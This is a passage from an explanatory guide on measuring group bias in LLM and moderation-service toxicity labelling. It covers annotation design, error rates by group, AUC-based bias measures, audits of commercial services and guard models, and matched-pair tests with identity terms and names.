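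The evidence points to a small but real gap for Black annotators and no stable pattern for other groups. The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones could differ. The studies pooled all the texts regardless of which group they mentioned. An LLM could match Black and White annotators equally often overall and still disagree more often with Black annotators on comments about Black people, which may be a small part of the data.

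Giorgi and colleagues did separate posts by target, but their LLMs were playing a role. They told Solar, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, to answer as a person with a given annotator's traits and relabel all of that annotator's posts. Solar's labels differed significantly by trait in only 65 of the 1,950 pairs of trait and target, compared with 900 for the human annotators. For example, Solar labelled less hate against bisexual people when playing a Christian than in other roles. Both Solar and the human annotators showed a bias in 36 pairs, but the strength and direction of Solar's bias were uncorrelated with those of the human bias (r = −0.105). Solar was a fairly weak hate speech detector, with an accuracy of 66%, but three other small models gave similar results. How a group of people labels posts is therefore a poor guide to how an LLM will label them when it plays a member of that group.

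### When an LLM estimates a group's view better than a person

*From Fallback to Frontline* argues that LLMs can outperform people at estimating what percentage of a group would call a text toxic. A group member who labels the text gives only one opinion, which can be far from the group's average. An LLM's estimate may be consistently too high or too low, but it hardly changes from one run to the next.

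If individual judgements within the group have variance s², the average of k members' labels has an expected squared error of s²/k. An LLM with bias b and variance v has an expected squared error of b² + v. The LLM is therefore the better estimator when b² + v < s²/k, which is most likely when k is small and the group is divided.

The researchers tested this on 120 comments, each labelled by an average of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. For women's judgements, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. That is a low standard, so the result is as much a reason to avoid small panels as to use LLMs. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, s² is 0.24, and the average of four labels will typically miss the true figure by about 24 percentage points.

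The advantage also has limits. The LLMs' errors were generally larger for less common groups, and larger for college-educated Black or Latino women than for college-educated people as a whole. People were better at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with the real differences, while the correlations for three of the LLMs were below 0.08. Averaging repeated runs of the same model doesn't help much either, because the bias remains. In Gemma 3 12B, training after pretraining cut the variance by a factor of 33 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. The paper suggests that safety training may be raising toxicity estimates.

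Even an accurate LLM estimate makes a poor reference label for testing another LLM, because the two models may share a bias. The estimates are more useful for planning, for example to find texts that are likely to divide a group and so need more human labels. The paper adds that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, however accurate the alternative.

### Building reference labels for group mentions

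The sample should start with texts from the pipeline's own data, with enough attacks, neutral mentions, counter-speech, dialect, slang and reclaimed slurs added to judge each kind separately. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, found that classifiers misjudge reclaimed slurs most often but can also mistake other queer terms for toxicity. Annotators should not see the LLM's label, and the instructions should forbid them from using an LLM themselves. Alipour and colleagues note that crowdworkers already use LLMs to save time.

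The next step is to write the definition and test it on a small batch. A screening test can remove careless annotators, but it can also train people to give the answers the researchers expect. Goyal and colleagues required candidates to get 75% of the screening questions right, but left out ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people to avoid dictating an answer on the disputed cases.

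For each group in the study, the team should recruit one pool of annotators from that group and another from outside it, and have both label the same texts. Texts in a dialect need annotators who speak it. If the two pools agree, either can supply the reference label. If they disagree, the team has to decide, before it sees the LLM's results, whose judgement counts. In a study of harm to a group, the team should normally use the group's own judgement.

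Text containing reclaimed slurs needs labels from several members of the group the slur targets. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators but had only two of them judge each combination of a sentence and a slur. Two people are too few to show how a community is divided. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six to nine members of the relevant community to label 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For example, when a post said that women wanted "a lemonade moment", one annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense.

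Agreement might have been higher if the annotators had received training or seen the author's profile, and the samples were small. Still, labels from one or two members can't represent a whole community. Chance and colleagues also used a method worth copying: they asked each reporting question twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author didn't. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black, but only 0.14 when the author was assumed not to be. The tool's apparent accuracy therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the author that most datasets leave out.

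The number of labels each text needs depends on how the team will use them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated a test comparing a model that reproduced human ratings with one that had 30% of its ratings scrambled. They looked for the fewest human labels needed to tell the models apart. On a large set of social media comments rated for toxicity, one label per comment was enough when the test used only the majority label. When it used the average error in the share of people who chose each label, the best number was 9 or 20 per comment, depending on how the simulation drew its raters. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, most measures required 40 to 100 labels per conversation.

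In other simulations, the number of raters needed per text also depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 texts, a comparison based on average error needed at least 25 raters per text. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, when ranking systems on a fixed budget, labelling each text once works better than labelling half as many texts twice. A team that only wants to know which of two models is better overall can therefore collect few labels per text, but a team that wants to know whether a particular text is a fair test of bias needs more.

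For group mentions, a reasonable plan is to collect five labels from each pool, then add more for any text on which either pool is split. With five labels on an evenly divided text, the estimated share has a standard error of 22 percentage points. This falls to 16 points with ten labels and 10 points with 25. Ten labels per pool is a sensible minimum for reclaimed slurs, where a split is likely from the start. The number of texts needed is calculated separately and depends on the error rates the team wants to compare.

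Finally, testers should store every label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. One strict annotator can affect dozens of texts, so labels from the same person aren't independent evidence. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Testers should also report error rates separately for texts on which nearly all annotators agree and texts on which they don't. Flagging a comment that 48% of gay annotators called toxic should count less heavily against an LLM annotator than flagging one that all of them called harmless.

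## Comparing error rates across groups

A team can use reference labels to check whether its labeller makes more mistakes on texts about some groups than on others. The team marks which texts mention each group, then calculates how often the labeller marks harmless texts as toxic and toxic texts as harmless, both for each group and for the remaining texts. The calculation is easy, but collecting enough texts and working out why two rates differ are harder.

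Searching for identity terms is the quickest way to find comments that mention a group, but it misses phrases such as "same-sex marriage". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used crowdworkers, who read 450,000 comments from online forums and marked the groups each one referred to.

### How accuracy hides a gap

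Suppose a team tests its labeller on 10,000 comments, 500 of which mention a particular group. Toxic comments make up 10% of those that mention the group and 10% of the rest. The labeller catches 80% of the toxic comments in each set, but it also flags 12% of the harmless comments that mention the group, compared with 2% of the other harmless comments.

| | Comments mentioning the group (500) | Other comments (9,500) |
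|---|---|---|
| **Toxic comments caught** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 760 of 950 (80%) |
| **Harmless comments flagged** | 54 of 450 (12%) | 171 of 8,550 (2%) |
| **Flags that are wrong** | 54 of 94 (57%) | 171 of 931 (18%) |
| **Accuracy** | 87.2% | 96.2% |

The labeller makes 425 mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 95.75%. A second labeller that flagged only 2% of harmless comments, whether or not they mention the group, would make 45 fewer mistakes and reach 96.2%. The two accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, although the first labeller is six times as likely to flag a harmless comment that mentions the group as one that doesn't. The first labeller's overall false positive rate of 2.5% doesn't show this disparity either, because 95% of the harmless comments don't mention the group.

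### How many texts an error rate needs

The 12% figure comes from 450 comments, and a different 450 would probably give a slightly different figure. For an error rate p measured on n texts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.12 × 0.88/450), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3 points, so the true rate probably lies between 9% and 15%. The 2% rate comes from many more comments and is accurate to about 0.3 points. The gap between the two rates is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

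The same audit measures under-flagging much less precisely. The sample has only 50 toxic comments that mention the group, so the margin of error on the 20% miss rate is 11 points either way. A labeller with a true miss rate of 30% could still produce the table above. Because toxic comments are rarer, an audit of this size can find over-flagging and easily overlook under-flagging.

To plan a sample, the team can rearrange the formula to find the number of texts needed for a margin of m, which is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m². Measuring a 20% miss rate to within 3 points requires about 680 toxic comments that mention the group. If 5% of comments mention the group and 10% of those are toxic, a random sample would need about 137,000 comments to include that many.

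Most teams will therefore look for extra toxic comments. Using the labeller's own flags to find them would leave out every toxic comment it missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged comments avoids this problem but is slow. In the example, 10 of the 406 unflagged comments about the group are toxic, so reviewers would read about 40 comments for each miss they found. Searching for slurs or using another detector is quicker but finds the more explicit attacks, so the resulting miss rate will probably be too low for implicit ones.

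Comparing two small groups takes more texts than comparing a small group with everything else. If the true false positive rates are 12% and 8%, a team needs about 880 harmless texts from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that some differences will be significant by chance. With eight groups and two error rates, there are 16 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 56%. A team can reduce this risk by choosing the groups it cares most about in advance, or by retesting any surprising gap on fresh texts.

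### Measures that don't depend on the threshold

When a labeller gives scores, its error rates depend on the threshold, and a gap between groups that doesn't appear at one threshold can be large at another. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed three measures that don't require a threshold. Each is an AUC, and they differ in where the toxic and the harmless text come from.

| Measure | Toxic text | Harmless text | What a low value indicates |
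|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup AUC** | Mentions the group | Mentions the group | The model can't tell toxic from harmless texts about the group |
| **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) | Doesn't mention the group | Mentions the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mentions the group | Doesn't mention the group | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

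A model might give harmless texts a score of 0.6 if they mention a demographic group and 0.1 if they don't, and give toxic texts 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate is zero whether or not a text mentions the group, so the labeller looks fair to people who write harmless comments about the group. But it misses every toxic text that doesn't mention the group. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches those texts but also flags every harmless text that mentions the group.

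The subgroup AUC is 1 in this example, so the model perfectly separates toxic from harmless texts about the group. But the BPSN AUC is 0, so no single threshold can work for both texts about the group and other texts. An error rate at one threshold can't distinguish this problem from a failure to separate toxic from harmless texts about the group. A separate threshold for the group could fix the first problem but would do little for the second. The BNSP AUC is the equivalent measure for under-flagging. When it is low, attacks on the group score below ordinary harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag much of that harmless text.

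Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw had trained on additional harmless text. On template sentences, the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for both "gay" and "homosexual", but BPSN AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.43. It nearly always scored toxic sentences containing "homosexual" above harmless ones containing the word, but more than half the time it scored a harmless sentence containing the word above a toxic sentence without it. The later version raised the two BPSN AUCs to 0.84 and 0.91. Testing on real comments revealed more bias than testing on templates, and the update helped much more with short comments than with long ones.

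A score can also be too high without changing these rankings. To detect this, the researchers compared harmless texts about a group with harmless texts from the rest of the sample. Their average equality gap is ½ minus the probability that a text from the rest of the sample scores higher than one about the group. It is 0 when the scores are similar and 0.5 when texts about the group always score higher. The update reduced the gap for "gay" only from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences containing the word still scored above nearly all other harmless sentences, so a user who set a low threshold would still flag too many of them.

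The AUC measures add nothing to the error rates when an LLM annotator answers only "toxic" or "harmless". If ties count as half, the AUC of such an annotator is (1 + share of toxic texts caught − share of harmless texts flagged)/2. In the worked example, the subgroup and BPSN AUCs are both 0.84 and the BNSP AUC is 0.89. To get more from these measures, the tester has to ask the model for a score, or run the prompt many times and use the share of "toxic" answers.

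### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues compared error rates by group for Perspective API and for moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, and the services may have changed since. Google's moderation service was the only one whose documentation said it was based on an LLM, PaLM 2. Perspective used smaller classifiers built on BERT, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose their model types. All five services returned scores for fixed categories, so none was an LLM annotator following a user's prompt.

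The researchers used four datasets. Civil Comments contains long forum comments published by Jigsaw, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts. The other two emphasise implicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains sentences written largely by a language model. Each cell in the table below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

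| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% (as printed) |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

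The error rates given for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen are probably wrong. On a sample that is half hateful, they would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop version by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match the reported accuracy either. A false positive rate of 3.3% and a false negative rate of 56.0% match both the reported accuracy and the reported F1, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. If so, OpenAI's service missed more than half of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, as did every other service except Google's.

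Google's lower miss rate came from flagging a large share of all text, including harmless text. In the most extreme case, it flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences, and Hartmann and colleagues put the false positive rate as high as 99%. Google flagged harmless sentences about disability at a similar rate. Its average false positive rate on ToxiGen, 39.1%, does not show how much higher the rate was for these two groups.

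The sample size can't explain such a result, but the choice of categories might. Besides categories such as "toxic" and "insult", Google's service scores texts for topics, including "religion & belief" and "health". For each service, the researchers chose the categories that best fitted a dataset and used the highest score among them. If they included Google's topic scores, a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability could count as hateful because the service had correctly recognised its subject. Some of the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, such as "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax", fit that explanation. However, the researchers report that the result held with other combinations of categories. In the workshop version, they called the result puzzling and said they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own.

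Under-flagging was at least as widespread. On ToxiGen and SBIC, most of the services often missed hate aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's also tended to miss hate aimed at Asian and Latino people. The researchers suspect that training data contains too few attacks on these groups for a classifier to learn to recognize them. This is the reverse of the problem with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

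The team used SHAP, which hides words in a text and measures how the score changes, to find which words contributed to the mistakes. Identity terms raised the scores of many harmless texts. "Gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among the five strongest contributors to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and 26 of Google's top 50 contributors were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful texts, so a condescending sentence about how brave disabled people are could go undetected. The researchers analysed only mistakes because of the cost, so their results don't show how often the same words contributed to correct labels.

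Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences that only named a group ranged from 6% of Perspective's false positives to 27% of Microsoft's. Factual descriptions of hateful events or topics made up 35% of Google's false positives. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of false positives, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% referred to the group by an unusual or disguised name, which suggests that the services also relied on familiar identity terms to detect attacks.

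These percentages are shares of each service's mistakes, so they can't be used to rank the services. Google had almost no false positives from reclaimed slurs in the sample, but it made so many other mistakes that this is weak evidence of how it handles those slurs. The sorting also depended partly on judgement. When the two researchers sorted the same texts independently, their agreement was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used the SHAP highlights to decide why a service had failed, so the sorting and the SHAP analysis aren't independent evidence.

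### Prompted LLMs and guard models

Unlike the commercial services, which mostly missed implicit hate, prompted LLMs often flag harmless text, at least when the prompt asks about a broad concept. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined 12 English datasets of hate, stereotypes and assumptions about gender and work. They asked four general-purpose models and Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, which of nine characteristics, such as race or disability, each text attacked or stereotyped. The models worked first from a written policy alone, then from the policy and ten similar labelled examples. Each cell in the table gives the two results in that order.

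| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in miss rates between characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18.4% → 18.6% | 44.0% → 35.9% | 51.0 → 75.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% → 74.6% | 10.8% → 2.1% | 60.5 → 30.0 points |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.9% → 77.5% | 8.9% → 2.3% | 60.3 → 34.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.7% → 55.7% | 15.3% → 4.6% | 43.3 → 27.4 points |
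| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68.7% → 55.2% | 13.6% → 7.5% | 36.9 → 19.9 points |

The general-purpose models flagged more than half of the texts that the datasets counted as unbiased, but some of the datasets' labels are questionable. One passage describes an atheist man remodelling his house so that each of his wives has a bedroom. It counts as unbiased because it reverses a stereotype about Mormons. A model that flags it is counted as wrong, but a reader might well agree with the flag. Llama 3.1 8B's false positive rate of 69% on such texts doesn't mean that it would flag 69% of ordinary remarks about a group.

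Llama Guard raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more, mostly in subtler material. Three of the datasets contained only biased texts, so each model's F1 on them can be converted into a miss rate. With ten examples, Llama Guard missed about 32% of the texts in a collection of implicit hate, 33% in SBIC and 66% in a collection of stereotypes. Llama 3.1 70B missed about 2%, 4% and 9%. Llama Guard did much better on the machine-written sentences in ToxiGen, where its F1 of 84 was the highest that Majumdar and colleagues list. This pattern fits its purpose of catching plainly unsafe chatbot messages. A team that used it to clean training data would remove slurs but leave many stereotypes in place.

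Examples also lowered Llama Guard's average miss rate by 8 points, but they widened the gap between the best- and worst-detected characteristics from 51 to 76 points. A model that flags an insult about a disabled person but labels it as being about age is counted as having missed disability. Some of the gap therefore comes from misidentifying the target, which wouldn't affect a pipeline that only classifies texts as toxic or not.

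Nationality and physical appearance were among the hardest targets for models of every kind. Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model in the test, was comparatively weak on disability, age and socioeconomic status, so size alone didn't remove the weakness on disability that the commercial services had shown. Models also had trouble with texts that attacked people for two characteristics at once. Llama Guard's miss rate for texts aimed at both gender and race differed by 54 percentage points from its rate for texts aimed at only one of the two, and the difference grew to 72 points when the model was given examples. For Llama 3.1 70B, examples reduced the difference from 26 points to 9.

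All these models date from 2024, and newer ones, such as those Wang and Song ran on HateCheck, do much better on some tests. Outside English, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 LLMs sort 5,000 Bangla comments into six categories, such as harassment, violence and not hateful. GPT-4o mini's F1 was only 42.4% when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. The study varied the identity the model was told to adopt, not the group in the text, so it shows poor performance in Bangla but not which groups the errors affected.

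### When a gap misleads

An apparent difference between groups can come from errors in the reference labels. In the worked example, suppose annotators had mistaken 20 toxic comments about the group for harmless ones, perhaps because the attacks were implicit. If the labeller flagged 16 of the 20, those flags would count as false positives. Correcting the labels would leave 38 wrong flags on 430 harmless comments and lower the false positive rate from 12% to about 9%. If annotators instead mistake harmless dialect for abuse, the labeller's wrong flags on those comments count as correct, and the measured false positive rate can be too low.

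Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. When Hartmann and colleagues read the texts that the services had supposedly missed, they judged about 11% of them not hateful. They were unsure about another 15%, which included some texts where they couldn't tell why the service had failed. They had already tried to limit the problem by using only samples on which at least three annotators agreed. A team can do the same check cheaply by having new annotators reread the errors along with some texts that the model labelled correctly. Rereading only the errors would bias the check in the model's favour.

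Texts about some groups are also harder to label. Suppose a labeller flags 1% of plain mentions and 25% of counter-speech for every group. If counter-speech makes up 10% of the harmless texts about one group and 40% of those about another, the false positive rates will be 3.4% and 10.6%. Although the labeller treats the groups identically, people who write about the second group lose about three times the share of their harmless posts. Both the overall rates and separate rates for plain mentions and counter-speech are worth reporting, because the overall rates describe the harm and the separate rates show where to repair the labeller. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms within otherwise identical sentences, partly because they recognised that differences in difficulty could distort their comparison.

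Error rates for small groups are unreliable even in large benchmarks. The Civil Comments sample in the same audit had 50,000 comments, but only 130 in the Latino group, half of them harmless. A false positive rate of 10% measured on 65 texts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. ToxiGen had 202 sentences about women, so a miss rate of 50% would have a margin of about 10 points. Even a labeller that makes no mistakes on 50 harmless texts could have a true false positive rate of about 6%.

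A model may also score highly because the test was in its training data. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the Jigsaw comments, because the service did much better on them than on any other dataset. Perspective reached an AUC of 97% on Civil Comments, which Perspective's own developer had published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. LLMs train on so much of the web that any public benchmark may be in their training data, and a group that appears only in old benchmarks could look better protected than it is.

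Benchmarks also contain far more hate than a platform does. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. Only about 0.7% were hateful on average. They tested Perspective, open classifiers and two small LLMs using average precision, which summarises the share of a model's flags that are correct across all thresholds. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this fall occurs because hate is rarer in the tweets, which leaves more room for false alarms. A model that guessed at random would score only about 0.7% on them.

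The targets differed too. Political groups and women were among the most frequent targets in the random tweets. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks related to gender in seven. Many definitions of hate speech don't protect political groups, so some of the misses involving them may reflect disagreement about what counts as hate speech. But a team that relied on a standard benchmark wouldn't have learned about either weakness.

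A random sample is realistic but contains few attacks on any one group. Tonneau and colleagues had 20,000 tweets from Kenya, but only about 40 (0.2%) were hateful, too few to divide by target and compare miss rates. It is better to measure each group's error rates on a sample with many texts about that group, and to use a random sample to estimate how common toxicity is in practice. Combining the two results gives the share of flags that will be wrong on the live platform. In the worked example, 57% of the flags on comments about the group were wrong when 10% of those comments were toxic. If the error rates stay the same but only 2% of those comments are toxic on the live platform, 88% of the flags will be wrong.

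## Matched-pair tests with identity terms, names and dialects

Comparing error rates between groups only works if the reference labels are right and the texts about each group are equally hard to label. A matched-pair test requires neither. The tester changes only the group that a text names or hints at, then compares the labels of the two versions. If a pipeline labels "my brother is gay" toxic and "my brother is straight" harmless, the changed word must account for the difference. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, only that it should be the same for both versions.

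### From a pair of sentences to a result

Pairs can come from templates, such as "I have a [group] neighbour", or from real posts in which the tester replaces an identity term. Templates are easy to control, but they are short and plain, so they can miss errors that only appear in messier text. Real posts often contain other references to the group. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a post about a mosque produces a sentence that few people would write, and that oddity may affect the model's label. The replacement should also match the original in tone. "Gay" pairs better with "straight" than with "heterosexual", which is more formal.

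Annotators then label each version under the pipeline's definition of toxicity. They should see the versions separately, mixed with other texts, so they don't notice the comparison. The tester keeps the pairs whose versions get the same label.

The remaining pairs go through the pipeline as ordinary texts do, with the same prompt, model version and access route. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both on the chat websites and through the programming interfaces that pipelines use. GPT-4o, serving as a judge, classed 18% of each model's replies on the websites as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's and 13% of GPT-5's through the programming interfaces. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but trying a few pairs in a chat window is a poor substitute for testing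 the pipeline.

Suppose "Being straight is great" gets a toxicity score of 0.31 and "Being gay is great" gets 0.55, a difference of 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pipeline flags only the second sentence. With a cut-off of 0.6 it would flag neither, and with 0.3 it would flag both, so a tester who looked only at labels would see no bias. Conversely, a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 gets different labels at a cut-off of 0.5, although the scores are nearly equal. If the pipeline produces scores, the tester should report both the average difference in scores and the share of pairs whose labels differ. If an LLM annotator answers only "toxic" or "harmless", the tester can report only the second measure.

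In a hypothetical test, a pipeline labels 500 pairs of harmless sentences:

| | Flagged with "straight" | Not flagged with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with "gay"** | 30 | 30 |
| **Not flagged with "gay"** | 10 | 430 |

The pipeline flags 12% of the sentences with "gay" and 8% of those with "straight". The gap of 4 percentage points comes from the 40 pairs with different labels. In 30 of them the pipeline flags only the "gay" sentence, and in 10 only the "straight" one. If the word made no difference, the split would be about even. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, measures the departure from an even split: (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10. Chance would produce a value this large about twice in a thousand tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. For scores, the tester can use a paired t-test, which divides the average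 difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs.

Pairing also reduces the number of texts needed. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 12% rate and an 8% rate, a test needs about 1,760 unrelated texts, but only about 390 pairs, or 780 texts, if pairs split as they do in the table. Pairs require fewer texts because both groups appear in the same sentences, so the difficulty is the same for both.

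Matched pairs provide less evidence when they resemble one another. A test that puts 50 pairs of group terms into 10 templates has 500 pairs but only 10 different sentences, and if the model misreads one template, 50 results would be distorted. To avoid overstating the evidence, the tester can average the differences within each template and then test the 10 averages. Some pairs should also swap terms within one group, such as "Emily" for "Molly", to measure how often labels change for trivial reasons.

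Testing many groups and models also requires a correction for chance findings. A common one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. The first k results count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these significant results should be false alarms.

### Swapping identity terms

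Hartmann and colleagues ran a swap test in 2024 on the five commercial moderation services whose error rates they had compared. They paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for a dominant group, such as "women" with "men" and "Muslims" with "Christians". They built 25,738 pairs of texts from the templates by Dixon and colleagues and another 9,190 from real posts in HateXplain.

Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, the same gap as in the worked example. The gap for the broader LGBTQ+ label was 0.05, so a test that used only that label would have missed most of the problem. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores of all five services in both sets of sentences. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI's had the weakest. Terms for Latino people mostly got lower scores than "white", which could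 help explain why some services miss hate aimed at Latino people.

The gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A score can't exceed 1, so adding an identity term can't raise the score of an already hateful sentence by much. Harmless sentences are therefore better for detecting over-flagging, but 85% of the pairs from HateXplain were hateful. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about disability because it was missing from the templates and appeared in only 31 of the real posts.

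Google's service had flagged harmless text about some minorities at very high rates, so the researchers expected a large gap between "Muslim" and "Christian". They didn't find one, and suggest that other words in the texts caused the false positives. Or the service's "religion & belief" category may have responded to the topic, which both versions share. A matched-pair test can't detect over-flagging that affects both versions equally. A pipeline that flagged every mention of religion would pass the test, and the problem would show only in its false positive rate.

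Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a larger test on seven systems: four prompted LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), Perspective API, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. They generated more than 1.3 million hateful, neutral and positive sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same phrases, so each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences.

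The four LLMs gave each sentence a score and a yes-or-no label for hate speech, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the cut-off that each model in effect applied to each group. They fitted a logistic regression in which a sentence with score s has probability 1/(1 + e^−(a + bs)) of being labelled "hate". The estimated cut-off is s = −a/b, the score at which that probability is one half.

The cut-off varied by group in all four LLMs. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians, around 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. If the Christian and Asian versions of a hateful sentence both scored 0.45, Mistral Large would probably label only the Christian version as hate speech, and a tester who compared only the scores would miss the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o labelled nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate, so their estimated cut-offs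 for those slurs were effectively zero. Those estimates are rough, since few such sentences can have had low scores.

OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services each used one cut-off for all groups, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. Their scores for otherwise identical sentences still varied by group, so the fixed cut-off didn't produce equal treatment. A matched-pair test should use the output the pipeline acts on, either the model's own label or a score with the team's cut-off applied.

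Results for one system also don't reliably predict results for another. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Only part of this variation comes from differences in how the systems treat particular groups, because some systems were stricter across all groups. For example, Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, compared with 0.514 for Perspective API.

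These models date from 2024, but newer ones can still treat groups differently in otherwise identical sentences. Wang and Song found that one current model missed more hate about women on HateCheck. This is also a matched comparison, because HateCheck puts several groups into the same statements.

### Names and stated identities

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested whether dialect and first names that suggest ethnicity change the labels that 19 LLMs assign. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the study collected more than 4 million judgements.

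To test names, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each pair compared a White name with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, aggressive or hireable. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for the White name.

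Most gaps were a few percentage points or less. Black names lowered ratings of self-discipline by 6.0 points. Asian names raised ratings of intelligence by 4.3 points and lowered ratings of confidence by 3.6. None of the 39 questions was about toxicity, and the closest were about aggression and anger. Black names made 18 of the 19 models more likely to call the person aggressive, but by an average of only 1.2 points. Contrary to the stereotype, 18 models rated people with Arab names as less angry.

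The largest average gap also went against the usual pattern of discrimination. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable, by an average of 7.6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid discrimination in hiring and overcorrected. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it shows the danger of checking only one question, because an auditor who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the models favoured minorities.

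The combination of 19 models, 39 questions and four groups gave 2,964 tests. If names had no effect, about 148 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at the same level, 116 remained significant: 37 for Arab names, 31 for Asian names, 30 for Black names and 18 for Hispanic names. On average, no more than about six of these should be false alarms.

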